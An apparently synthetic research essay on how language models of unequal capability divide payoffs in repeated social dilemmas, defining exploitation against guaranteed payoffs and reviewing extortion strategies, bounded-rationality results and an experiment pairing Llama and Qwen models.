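# Exploitation and payoff transfer between language models of unequal capability in social dilemmas

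## What counts as exploitation when two models are unequal

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, yet all players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used such games since the 1950s to study when self-interested parties cooperate. More recently, researchers have begun running them with large language models, because people now let these models negotiate, buy and sell on their behalf.

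Much of that work pairs a model with copies of itself or with a fixed rule. In practice the two sides will often differ, as when one firm pays for the newest model and its supplier uses a cheap one. Call the stronger model S and the weaker one W. S might take payoff from W that it could not take from an equal. It might cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating when W cooperates and withdrawing cooperation when W defects. Or it might play W exactly as it plays a copy of itself, in which case W's weakness doesn't affect S's behavior but may still affect the score. People use "exploitation" loosely for several of these results, so it needs a definition that can be checked against a table of payoffs.

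### The games

The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 language models a version with the following payoffs, the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
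|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cares only about its own points does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting scores 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0. Two such players therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any four payoffs in this order produce the same dilemma. Some writers also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. That holds here, since 3 is more than 2.5, so two players cannot beat steady cooperation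 by taking turns defecting on each other.

Repetition changes the problem because a player can answer a defection in the next round, but how much it changes depends on whether the players know when the game ends. Suppose they know there are ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because no later round remains in which to answer a defection. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People mostly do not play that way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not defect every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much like people in games of unknown length, except in the last few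 rounds.

Even a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate if the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose its partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. Defecting against this partner gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defection therefore brings no net gain if the players can expect at least one more round on average, which means that the chance of another round after each one is at least one half.

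Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) drew on a tournament of this kind to argue that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner within a match. Over ten rounds against a player who always defects, it scores 0 once and 1 nine times, an average of 0.9, while the defector averages 1.4. It does well in tournaments because it scores 3 so often against other players.

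The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players decides whether to contribute an endowment to a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a number between 1 and n, and every player gets an equal share, whether or not they contributed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, used three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other two gain 0.5 each. Players who start with 1 unit each end with 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone contributor ends with 0.5, while the other two end with 1.5.

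### Transfer and waste

Write V(A,B) for the average payoff per round that model A earns when its partner is model B. Where a game gives the players different roles, the average should cover both. A model's own-copy benchmark is V(A,A), its average payoff against another instance of itself. Four quantities then describe an unequal pair:

- the payoff gap, V(S,W) − V(W,S);
- S's gain over its own-copy benchmark, V(S,W) − V(S,S);
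- W's loss against its own-copy benchmark, V(W,S) − V(W,W), a negative number when W does worse than among its own copies;
- the change in the total, [V(S,W) + V(W,S)] − [V(S,S) + V(W,W)].

Some benchmark of this sort is hard to avoid. An average payoff of 2.5 in a prisoner's dilemma is neither good nor bad in itself, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that in such games one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of agents. A model's own copies are the smallest population available.

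In an invented example, both models earn 3.0 per round against their own copies, which in this game means that they always cooperate with them. Against each other, S earns 3.8 and W earns 1.6, a payoff gap of 2.2. S is 0.8 above its benchmark and W is 1.4 below. Their combined payoff falls from 6.0 to 5.4 per round, so of the 1.4 points that W lost, S received 0.8 and neither model received the other 0.6.

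These averages could come from 100 rounds in which both models cooperate in 52, S defects alone in 44, and both defect in 4. Together, the models earn 6 points in a round when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects, and 2 when both defect. Compared with mutual cooperation, the 44 lone defections therefore lose 44 points and the 4 mutual defections lose 16, which accounts for the 60 missing points. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator always lowers the combined total, because the defector gains 2 points and the partner loses 3.

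The payoff gap alone would not have revealed any of this, and it can be misleading. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, reports such a gap for mixed groups, calculated as the minority model's mean payoff minus the majority model's. One of its games is El Farol, in which a bar is worth visiting only when it is not crowded. In one arrangement, a Llama agent among Claude agents finished 1.22 points ahead of them, but its payoff was −0.35, so both sides lost.

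W can also benefit from playing S even when S earns more. Suppose that W cannot sustain cooperation among its own copies and earns only 1.5 with them, while S earns 3.0 with its own. When the two play each other, W earns 2.2 and S earns 3.1. S is ahead by 0.9, but W earns 0.7 more than it did with its own copies, and S earns 0.1 more.

### Where an unequal share ends and exploitation begins

In the first example W earned only 1.6 points per round, but that is more than it could have secured alone. The guaranteed payoff in this prisoner's dilemma is 1, because a player who defects in every round earns at least that much whatever the partner does. In the three-player public goods game it is the endowment of 1, and in a trade it is the value of walking away without a deal. The surplus is what the players earn together above what they would get without cooperating. Here it is 5.4 minus 2, or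 3.4 points per round, of which S takes 2.8 and W takes 0.6. This result is an unequal share, because S takes most of the surplus but W is still better off than it would be under mutual defection.

Now suppose S earns 4.0 and W earns only 0.5. W would have earned at least twice as much by defecting in every round, whatever S did. S does well because W keeps cooperating while S defects. A pairing counts as exploitation when one model gains because the other falls below the payoff it could have guaranteed itself.

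The folk theorems give a theoretical reason for drawing the line there. These results about repeated games show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible division in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than its guaranteed payoff. A split of 3.8 and 1.6 could therefore be stable between two players who both understand the game perfectly, and one player may even be able to hold the other to such a share with an extortion strategy. The same reasoning cannot justify a payoff of 0.5 for W, because W could do better by switching to the simplest strategy in the game. Exploitation in the strict sense, unlike a merely unequal share, is therefore evidence that the weaker model is making an error or is disposed to keep cooperating despite its losses.

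The table compares four invented pairings. In all of them both models earn 3.0 against their own copies.

| What happens | S earns | W earns | Payoff gap | S against benchmark | W against benchmark | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S defects alone in 44% of rounds | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| S defects alone in 70% of rounds | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
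| S always defects, W cooperates half the time | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| W always defects, S plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.7 |

The third pairing is exploitation, but looking only at S's gain over its benchmark would miss it. S earned 3.0, the same as it would have earned by cooperating with a copy of itself, so that gain is zero. But S would have earned only 1 had W defected too, so its extra 2 points come from W's misplaced cooperation, and W is well below its guaranteed payoff. None of W's loss against its benchmark became a gain for S over its own.

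In the fourth pairing, S, the stronger model, cooperates on its first move, sees how W plays, and then stops cooperating. S averages 0.9, below the guaranteed payoff of 1, and W averages more than 1. Taken literally, this means the weaker model has exploited the stronger, but a shortfall of that size is normal for conditional cooperation in short games. How far a model falls below the guaranteed payoff matters more than whether it falls below it. The more important result is that both models end far short of 3.0.

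Data from Tewolde and colleagues show something close to exploitation in the strict sense. Their one-shot prisoner's dilemma pays 3, 2, 1 or 0, so the guaranteed payoff is again 1. Five of their six agents ran on recent models and almost always defected. The sixth ran on the older GPT-4o and cooperated about half the time. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 across its match-ups, while the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. The evidence is thin, since each match-up had only three repetitions and the error on GPT-4o's figure is about 0.15, but the direction is what one would expect when an agent sometimes cooperates with defectors.

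The same experiment shows a limit of one-shot games as a test of exploitation. If two models both defect against their own copies, their benchmarks already equal the guaranteed payoff. S then has no cooperation to take advantage of, so we learn very little from a payoff gap of zero about how S would treat a weaker partner that did cooperate.

### Which model is the stronger one

All of these measures require ranking the models by capability, which researchers have to do by proxy. One proxy is size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the model, though developers don't publish this for every model. Another is product tier, meaning where the model falls in its developer's range from cheaper to more expensive. Anthropic, for instance, sells Haiku as its budget line and Opus as its top one.

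A third is a general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve, σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It estimates all of these jointly from the observed scores, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

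The proxies often rank models differently. In an edition of the index covering models up to September 2025, Epoch AI scored Qwen2.5-32B at 128.4 and the much larger Llama 3-70B at 121.8. Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, scored 114.0, below the 116.4 of Llama 3-8B, which is less than a twentieth of its size. Parameter counts don't reflect the improvements in training methods and data between the two. Tiers are also unreliable for comparing models from different developers. GPT-5 mini, a scaled-down model by name, scored 144.1 at its high reasoning setting, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 140.6 with extended thinking. A single model's rank can also depend on its settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it.

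The index has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and that a model's standing in mathematics can differ from its general standing. A more basic worry for social dilemmas is that the benchmarks behind such rankings hardly test strategic interaction. Tewolde and colleagues reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks on public leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that concern multi-agent systems. A model that ranks higher on coding and mathematics may have no advantage in bargaining or in noticing that a partner has stopped cooperating. It seems reasonable to call one model stronger when the proxies agree and the gap is large, but the label should carry little weight when the models are a few index points apart.

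Even when it is clear which model is more capable, a payoff gap does not show that capability caused it, because unequal models usually differ in other ways too. Developers train for different dispositions, and Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning capability or model generation. A model's position in the game (its role or place in the order of play) can also decide who extracts payoff, as *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found in some of its games between four models. In the same experiments, letting the models write out a chain of thought before choosing reduced the contrast between pairings that cooperated and pairings that collapsed into defection. The wording of the prompt can also change how models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*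 (2026) attributed 17.0% of the variance across its experimental conditions to the interaction between the model and the language of the prompt, more than to the scale of the payoffs. The best way to limit these confounds would be to have a large and a small model from the same family play each other in both positions, with the same prompt and reasoning setting.

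## What game theory predicts when one player is more sophisticated

Some results in game theory favor the player who understands the game better, while others favor the more limited player, provided the opponent knows about the limits. Much depends on which player can commit to a way of playing and leave the other to adapt.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio in which the two divide the surplus. Call the players X and Y, their average payoffs per round s_X and s_Y, and the payoff of mutual defection P. X can enforce

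s_X − P = k(s_Y − P)

for any k of 1 or more, whatever Y does. With k = 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

X needs only a memory-one strategy, which sets the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Press and Dyson prove that Y gains nothing from a longer memory, because for any longer-memory strategy Y might use, some memory-one strategy would produce the same results against X.

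To see why the rule holds, count how often X cooperates over a long match. Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, X alone cooperates, X alone defects, and both defect. X therefore cooperates in a share v1 + v2 of the rounds. But X's four probabilities, p1 to p4, determine what X does after each result, so the same share must also equal p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. Subtracting gives

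(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

Y's play changes the share of rounds that end in each result, but the equation holds against any Y. X alone chooses the coefficients. If X makes the coefficient for each result proportional to (X's points − P) − k(Y's points − P), the equation becomes the rule above. Press and Dyson derive the same rule using a determinant that X can force to zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

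Their worked example has k = 3 and the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Previous round | X's points − 1 | Y's points − 1 | X's figure minus 3 × Y's | Divided by 26 | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| X alone cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| X alone defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

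Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same ratio.

Suppose Y always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which X cooperates. Then c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. X earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X's gain over the baseline of 1 is therefore 30/11 and Y's is 10/11, which is the intended ratio of three to one.

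Y can't improve on this by cooperating less. If Y cooperates at random half the time, Y averages 1.52 and X 2.56. If Y never cooperates, both end up with 1. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that kept making small changes to raise its own score against k = 5. In every run, X ended up with the maximum of 3.94 and Y with 1.59, though they had no proof that this always happens. X can't raise k without limit. As k grows, X's best score approaches 13/3, but Y's approaches 1, at which point Y no longer has a reason to cooperate.

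By the definitions given earlier, this is an unequal share and not exploitation, because Y can't average less than 1 point per round. Under X's rule, Y could average less than 1 only if X did too, and that is impossible because their scores add up to at least 2 in every round. Extortion also lowers their combined score to 62/11 per round, or about 5.64, from the 6 they would get through mutual cooperation.

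All of this assumes that Y raises its own score without thinking about X, which makes Y what Press and Dyson call an evolutionary player. A player with a theory of mind, meaning one that realizes X might change strategy in response, can defect and wait for better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. With k = 3, Y loses about 0.91 points per round by refusing and X loses about 2.73, so X has the stronger reason to give way. But if X has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", X won't notice the refusal, and Y loses the 0.91 points without getting better terms.

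A partner can prevent X from gaining by extortion without any insight into X. Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy with k = 1, so it enforces equal scores. When it meets an extortioner with k = 3, the only scores that satisfy both rules are 1 for each player. Two extortioners also score 1 each. An extortioner's own-copy benchmark is therefore the guaranteed payoff, and it needs a cooperative, adaptable partner to do better.

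The evidence from people is mixed. In the first laboratory test, by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes the implications of this result, arguing that participants may have had too little opportunity to learn that giving in would earn them more.

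### Generosity in populations

Extortion looks even worse in a population where players can copy successful strategies. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that a different kind of zero-determinant strategy, called generous, takes over in such a population. A generous strategy measures both players' scores against the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3 points each, instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If the pair falls short of 3 points each, the generous player takes the larger part of the shortfall, so it can never outscore its partner.

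For illustration, take a generous player whose shortfall is always one and a half times its partner's. Cooperation probabilities of 1, 7/13, 1/2 and 1/13, in the same order as before, achieve this with the payoffs used here. Match it against the extortioner with k = 3, and the average payoffs are as follows:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1.00 | 1.86 |
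| Generous player earns | 1.29 | 3.00 |

An extortioner beats a generous player in a direct match, 1.86 to 1.29. But in a group of five or more, where everyone plays everyone else, a single generous player among extortioners has a higher average payoff than the extortioners do, because they mostly play each other and earn only 1 in those matches. A single extortioner among generous players earns 1.86, while the generous players earn close to 3.

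Stewart and Plotkin prove that in any population of more than two players, selection favors replacing an extortionate strategy with a suitable generous one. They also simulated populations in which players tended to copy those who scored better. Populations of 100 that began with extortion moved to generosity. When any memory-one strategy could arise, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations.

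Generosity must be limited, though. In a large population, Stewart and Plotkin require the generous player's shortfall to be less than twice its partner's. Against a partner that always defects, even the mild version above averages only 0.86, slightly below the guaranteed payoff, while the defector averages 1.57.

This argument is about which strategies spread, and it would apply to language models if users switched to whichever model earned more. It doesn't tell a sophisticated player how to treat a particular weak partner. I would also be wary of looking for a single best strategy, if tournaments are a guide. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

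### The tyranny of the weak

An extortioner succeeds by sticking to a rule and leaving the partner to adapt. A player that can't do anything else also sticks to a rule, and its incapacity may make the commitment more convincing. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality: The tyranny of the weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) considered a repeated game between an unrestricted player and one who can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton plays a set move in each state, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

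Gilboa and Samet show that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine. Roughly, the player works out how the machine behaves and then plays the best reply. The weaker player can anticipate this and, in some cases, use it for what Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

For example, suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the weaker player W uses a three-state machine that defects until the stronger player S has cooperated twice in a row, then cooperates once and starts again. S's best response is to cooperate twice, scoring 0 each time, and then defect when the machine cooperates, scoring 5. This gives S an average of 1.67 and W an average of 3.33. If S always defected, it would average only 1. S therefore does better by accepting the unequal split, even though it fully understands W's strategy. Refusing to cooperate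 might get a more flexible partner to change its strategy, but this machine's strategy is fixed.

The weaker player gains from its limits only if they happen to take the right form, or if someone chose its machine with the opponent's reply in mind. A machine that always cooperates is even simpler, but S would defect against it in every round, earning 5 and leaving it with 0.

The theorem also covers only machines that can get from any state to any other. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, explains that this condition rules out "vengeful" strategies, which may punish a player forever for one early move. Tit-for-tat satisfies the condition, but grim trigger doesn't, because it never returns to cooperation. Against a vengeful machine, S may trigger permanent punishment while still learning how the machine works. Fortnow and Whang therefore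 judge S only on what it could still achieve after a grace period.

Learning an opponent's strategy can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. For any method the sophisticated player might use, some such machine with 20 states will keep defecting for more than half a million rounds. In a match of realistic length, a player that would eventually win may therefore gain nothing from its sophistication.

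Gilboa and Samet also show that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unrestricted player can hold the weak player to its guaranteed payoff in the long run. The weak player has leverage in a social dilemma because the unrestricted player also loses when cooperation fails.

### Cooperating until near the end

Extortion and blackmail need a long game with no fixed end. Many experiments instead have a fixed number of rounds, and backward induction implies that two fully rational players will defect from the start. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about one player's sophistication is enough to change this prediction.

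"Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" models a rational player whose partner assigns a small probability δ to the possibility that the player can play only tit-for-tat. If the rational player ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is not limited to tit-for-tat, and both defect for the rest of the game. Defecting early therefore brings a single gain and forfeits the cooperation that might have followed, so the rational player does better by imitating tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. Its partner knows this, and so has good reason to cooperate whether or not it believes the player can play only tit-for-tat.

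Kreps and colleagues put a limit on how long the final phase can last. With the payoffs used here, that limit is 6/δ + 2 rounds. If δ is 10%, the rational player imitates tit-for-tat at least until 62 rounds remain, whether the game has a hundred rounds or ten thousand. They note that their bounds are loose and that cooperation can last much longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and judged that it predicted behavior well.

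Even if the partner knows that the rational player is only pretending, the pretence can continue as long as the rational player isn't sure that the partner knows. If instead each player is unsure only whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation is possible but no longer guaranteed.

This suggests that the weaker player in an unequal pair is quite well protected if it has a reputation for simple reciprocity. Even if S is certain that W plays tit-for-tat, S's best plan over ten rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. S then averages 3.2 per round and W averages 2.7. Final-round defection is also worth checking for when language models know how long the game is.

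### People in mixed groups

None of these models describes players who make more mistakes than their partners, though this may be the most common kind of inequality in practice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied such differences with 214 people at the University of Heidelberg. Participants took the Raven test, which measures reasoning ability with 36 visual patterns to complete, and returned on a later day to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

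In eight sessions the researchers grouped people with others on the same side of the median score, and in another eight they mixed the two groups. They did not tell participants how they had formed the groups, and only one participant mentioned intelligence when asked. Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. When a game ended, players moved to a new random partner, for up to 42 games. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units, and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12. Defecting on a cooperator gained only 2 units, so players who understood the game had little reason to risk it.

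Test scores did not predict whether people cooperated in their first round, but differences emerged with experience. Over the first 20 games, people in high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than people in mixed sessions and earned 2.5 units more per round. People in low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22 points less often than people in mixed sessions and earned 5.6 units less per round. In later games, the high-scoring sessions no longer had a statistically significant lead over the mixed ones, while the low-scoring sessions remained 5.7 units behind.

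Mixing therefore raised the low scorers' earnings by roughly twice as much as it lowered the high scorers', and total earnings rose. These figures compare averages for whole sessions, and the mixed sessions include both kinds of player, but the direction is fairly clear. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups. Always defecting was among the best-fitting descriptions of their play 29% of the time when they played among themselves, but 13% of the time in mixed groups.

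High scorers were less likely to cooperate after a partner defected when they played in mixed groups than when they played among other high scorers. Proto and colleagues trace this harshness to mistakes. They estimate that people chose the wrong action for their strategy 7.1% of the time in low-scoring sessions, 3.8% in mixed sessions and 2.8% in high-scoring ones. In their evolutionary model, frequent mistakes favor less forgiving strategies, shifting play from tit-for-tat toward grim trigger, and from both toward constant defection. A stronger player may therefore respond harshly to cope with an unreliable partner rather than to take more from it.

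The players didn't know whom they were facing, which probably mattered. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In a game where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, disclosure led the more intelligent players to try to force the one they preferred when the two outcomes were not very unequal. A language model that knows its partner is weaker might therefore behave differently from one that has to find out during play.

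### Rival predictions for an unequal pair

These accounts lead to quite different results for S and W. The figures below come from the examples above.

| Account | S earns | W earns | What the moves should look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| S extorts and W adapts | 3.73 | 1.91 | S sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, and W learns to cooperate more |
| S extorts and W refuses | 1.00 | 1.00 | Cooperation collapses and does not recover unless S offers better terms |
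| W's limits force S to adapt | 1.67 | 3.33 | S repeatedly cooperates while W defects |
| S respects a reputation for tit-for-tat, ten rounds | 3.20 | 2.70 | Both cooperate until S defects in the last round |
| S teaches an error-prone W | Below its own-copy benchmark | Above its own-copy benchmark | W cooperates more than with its own copies, and S is slow to forgive |

In all of these accounts, W gets at least the guaranteed payoff of 1, because they assume that W either acts in its own interest or follows a rule that happens to protect that interest. The machine that always cooperates does neither, and S can exploit it with very little sophistication.

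The moves matter as much as the averages, especially in short matches. S's half-point lead in the ten-round example comes entirely from the last round, but someone who saw only the totals could mistake it for mild extortion. A real extortioner could also miss its three-to-one rule by a wide margin over ten rounds, because the rule holds only for long-run averages.

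## A small model that defects against larger ones

In an experiment by Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos, the weakest model was the one that defected, and the stronger models responded by giving up on cooperation. Theory mostly predicts instead that the stronger player will exploit the weaker one.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* uses four open models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters. All four came out in 2024, and newer models cooperate at very different rates. Llama-3-8B is the smallest of the four, and it also ranks below Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B on the Epoch index. The larger models are harder to rank against each other, so the useful contrast is between Llama-3-8B and the rest.

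The models played four games of 50 rounds each: the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), two coordination games (the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes), and the zero-sum game matching pennies. A system prompt told each model to maximize its own cumulative payoff "over many rounds". The prompts included the current round number but not the last, so the models had no reason to defect from the start by backward induction.

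The models also played each game in three reasoning modes. In the direct mode, the model answered with one word. In the chain-of-thought mode, it reasoned step by step before answering, and in the scratchpad mode, it was told in the prompt that the opponent would not see its reasoning. Every model played every other in both seats, for 12 ordered pairings. With ten repeats of each combination of game, mode and pairing, there were 1,440 matches.

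### Nash distance

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos summarize each match by its Nash distance, which measures how far the players' overall frequencies of play lie from the nearest Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. They calculate the share of rounds in which each player chose each of the two actions, combine both players' shares into one point, and take the straight-line distance from that point to the equilibrium.

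In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. If one player cooperates in a share a of the rounds and the other in a share b, the distance is therefore √(2a² + 2b²). It is 0 if both always defect, 1.41 if one always cooperates and the other always defects, and 2 if both always cooperate.

The measure counts how often each action occurred but ignores the order, and it gives the same value whichever player cooperated. A low distance also doesn't indicate good play, since two models that defect for 50 rounds have a distance of 0 but miss most of the available points.

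### Three rounds of cooperation, then none

When answering directly, the three larger models cooperated with their own copies in every round of every repeat, which gives a distance of 2.00. They did the same with each other in all six pairings. Copies of Llama-8B had a distance of 0.04, which would result if each copy cooperated once in 50 rounds.

Every pairing of Llama-8B with a larger model ended up between 0.07 and 0.09, regardless of seat order. The larger models, which had always cooperated elsewhere, almost always defected in these pairings.

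The distances narrow down the possible payoffs without determining them. A distance of about 0.08 is consistent with a larger model that cooperates for three rounds, earns nothing in them, and then defects for the other 47. In that case, Llama-8B earns 3 × 5 + 47 = 62 points and the larger model earns 47.

| Points over 50 rounds (arithmetic) | Larger model | Llama-8B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
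| Each against its own copy | 150 | about 52 | about 202 |
| Against each other | 47 | 62 | 109 |
| If both had always cooperated | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Llama-8B finishes 15 points ahead of its partner and about 10 above its own-copy benchmark. The larger model finishes 103 below its benchmark, losing roughly ten points for each one that Llama-8B gains. Mutual defection would give the two models a combined 100 points. Cooperation could have added 200 to that total, but they added 9.

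This is at most slight exploitation. The larger model ends 3 points short of its guaranteed 50, a normal loss from finding out that a partner defects. If Llama-8B had cooperated in one of those three opening rounds, it would have scored 60 and the larger model would have scored its guaranteed 50.

The defection does not look shrewd either. The larger models kept cooperating with every partner that cooperated with them, so Llama-8B could probably have scored close to 150 points by cooperating too. Defecting put it 15 points ahead but left it nearly 90 points short of that total.

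The larger models' play looks like conditional cooperation, but we can't tell which kind from these matches. Llama-8B almost never cooperated, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have produced nearly the same moves against it. We also can't tell whether the larger models would have accepted a gradual return to cooperation.

These results also offer some evidence on the opposite worry, that a stronger model will exploit a cooperative weaker one. Qwen-72B could have gained 2 points in any round by defecting on Qwen-32B, a model from the same family less than half its size. It never did so in 50 rounds, and no payoff was transferred between them. This is a weak test, however, because both models cooperate by default under this prompt.

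Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the collapse contagious, but every match had only two players, and the larger models kept cooperating with each other. The matches do not show how one defector would affect a whole population.

Chain-of-thought reasoning changed the baseline set by games between copies of the same model. Copies of Llama-70B went from a distance of 2.00 to 0.00, meaning they defected on each other nearly every time and earned about 50 points each instead of 150. Copies of Qwen-32B averaged 0.44 and copies of Qwen-72B averaged 0.29, with large differences between repeats. A larger model that defects against its own copies after reasoning has far fewer points to lose by playing Llama-8B instead. The contrast between the pairings was smaller with a chain of thought, but it remained. Results varied even more in the scratchpad mode, with own-copy averages between 0.84 and 1.34 for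 the three larger models.

### Who sits where

The other games show payoff gaps that have little to do with which model is stronger.

In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails. Player A wins if the choices match, player B wins if they differ, and the loser gives the winner a point. A player can protect itself by choosing at random. The larger models instead alternated between heads and tails, almost in step with each other. Each therefore chose heads about half the time. The Nash distance was at most 0.04, close to perfect, even though player A was winning most of the rounds.

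Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report an advantage of up to 64 points for seat A in the direct mode. A player can win at most 50 points in 50 rounds, so this must be the gap between the two players' scores, 32 and −32, which corresponds to 41 wins and 9 losses. When the only change was to ask the models for a chain of thought, the advantage moved to seat B in eleven of the twelve pairings.

When the models always picked their most probable answer instead of sampling, player A won all 50 rounds between two copies of Llama-70B, and all 50 between two copies of Qwen-72B. Each match ended with a 100-point gap. The losing copy had the correct payoffs in its prompt and a full record of its defeats, but it never changed its pattern.

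The battle of the sexes has a similar bias. Both players want to choose the same event, but A prefers the opera (2 points for A, 1 for B) and B prefers football (1 for A, 2 for B). If they choose differently, neither gets any points. In eleven of the twelve direct pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the opera. Fifty rounds of opera give A 100 points and B 50, regardless of which model is A. Opera was also the first action listed in the prompt, so the models may have favored the first label rather than the first player.

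If the stronger model had always played in seat A, these gaps would have looked like the result of its greater capability. Averaging each model's score over both seats removes most of this problem. In the battle of the sexes, for example, two models that always meet at the opera average 75 points each across the two seats.

### The words on the actions

The cooperation of the larger models turns out to depend heavily on vocabulary. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos varied the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma step by step and let each model play its own copy in the direct mode. These are the average cooperation rates of player A:

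| Prompt | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named, but without stating the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Presented as an unnamed task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
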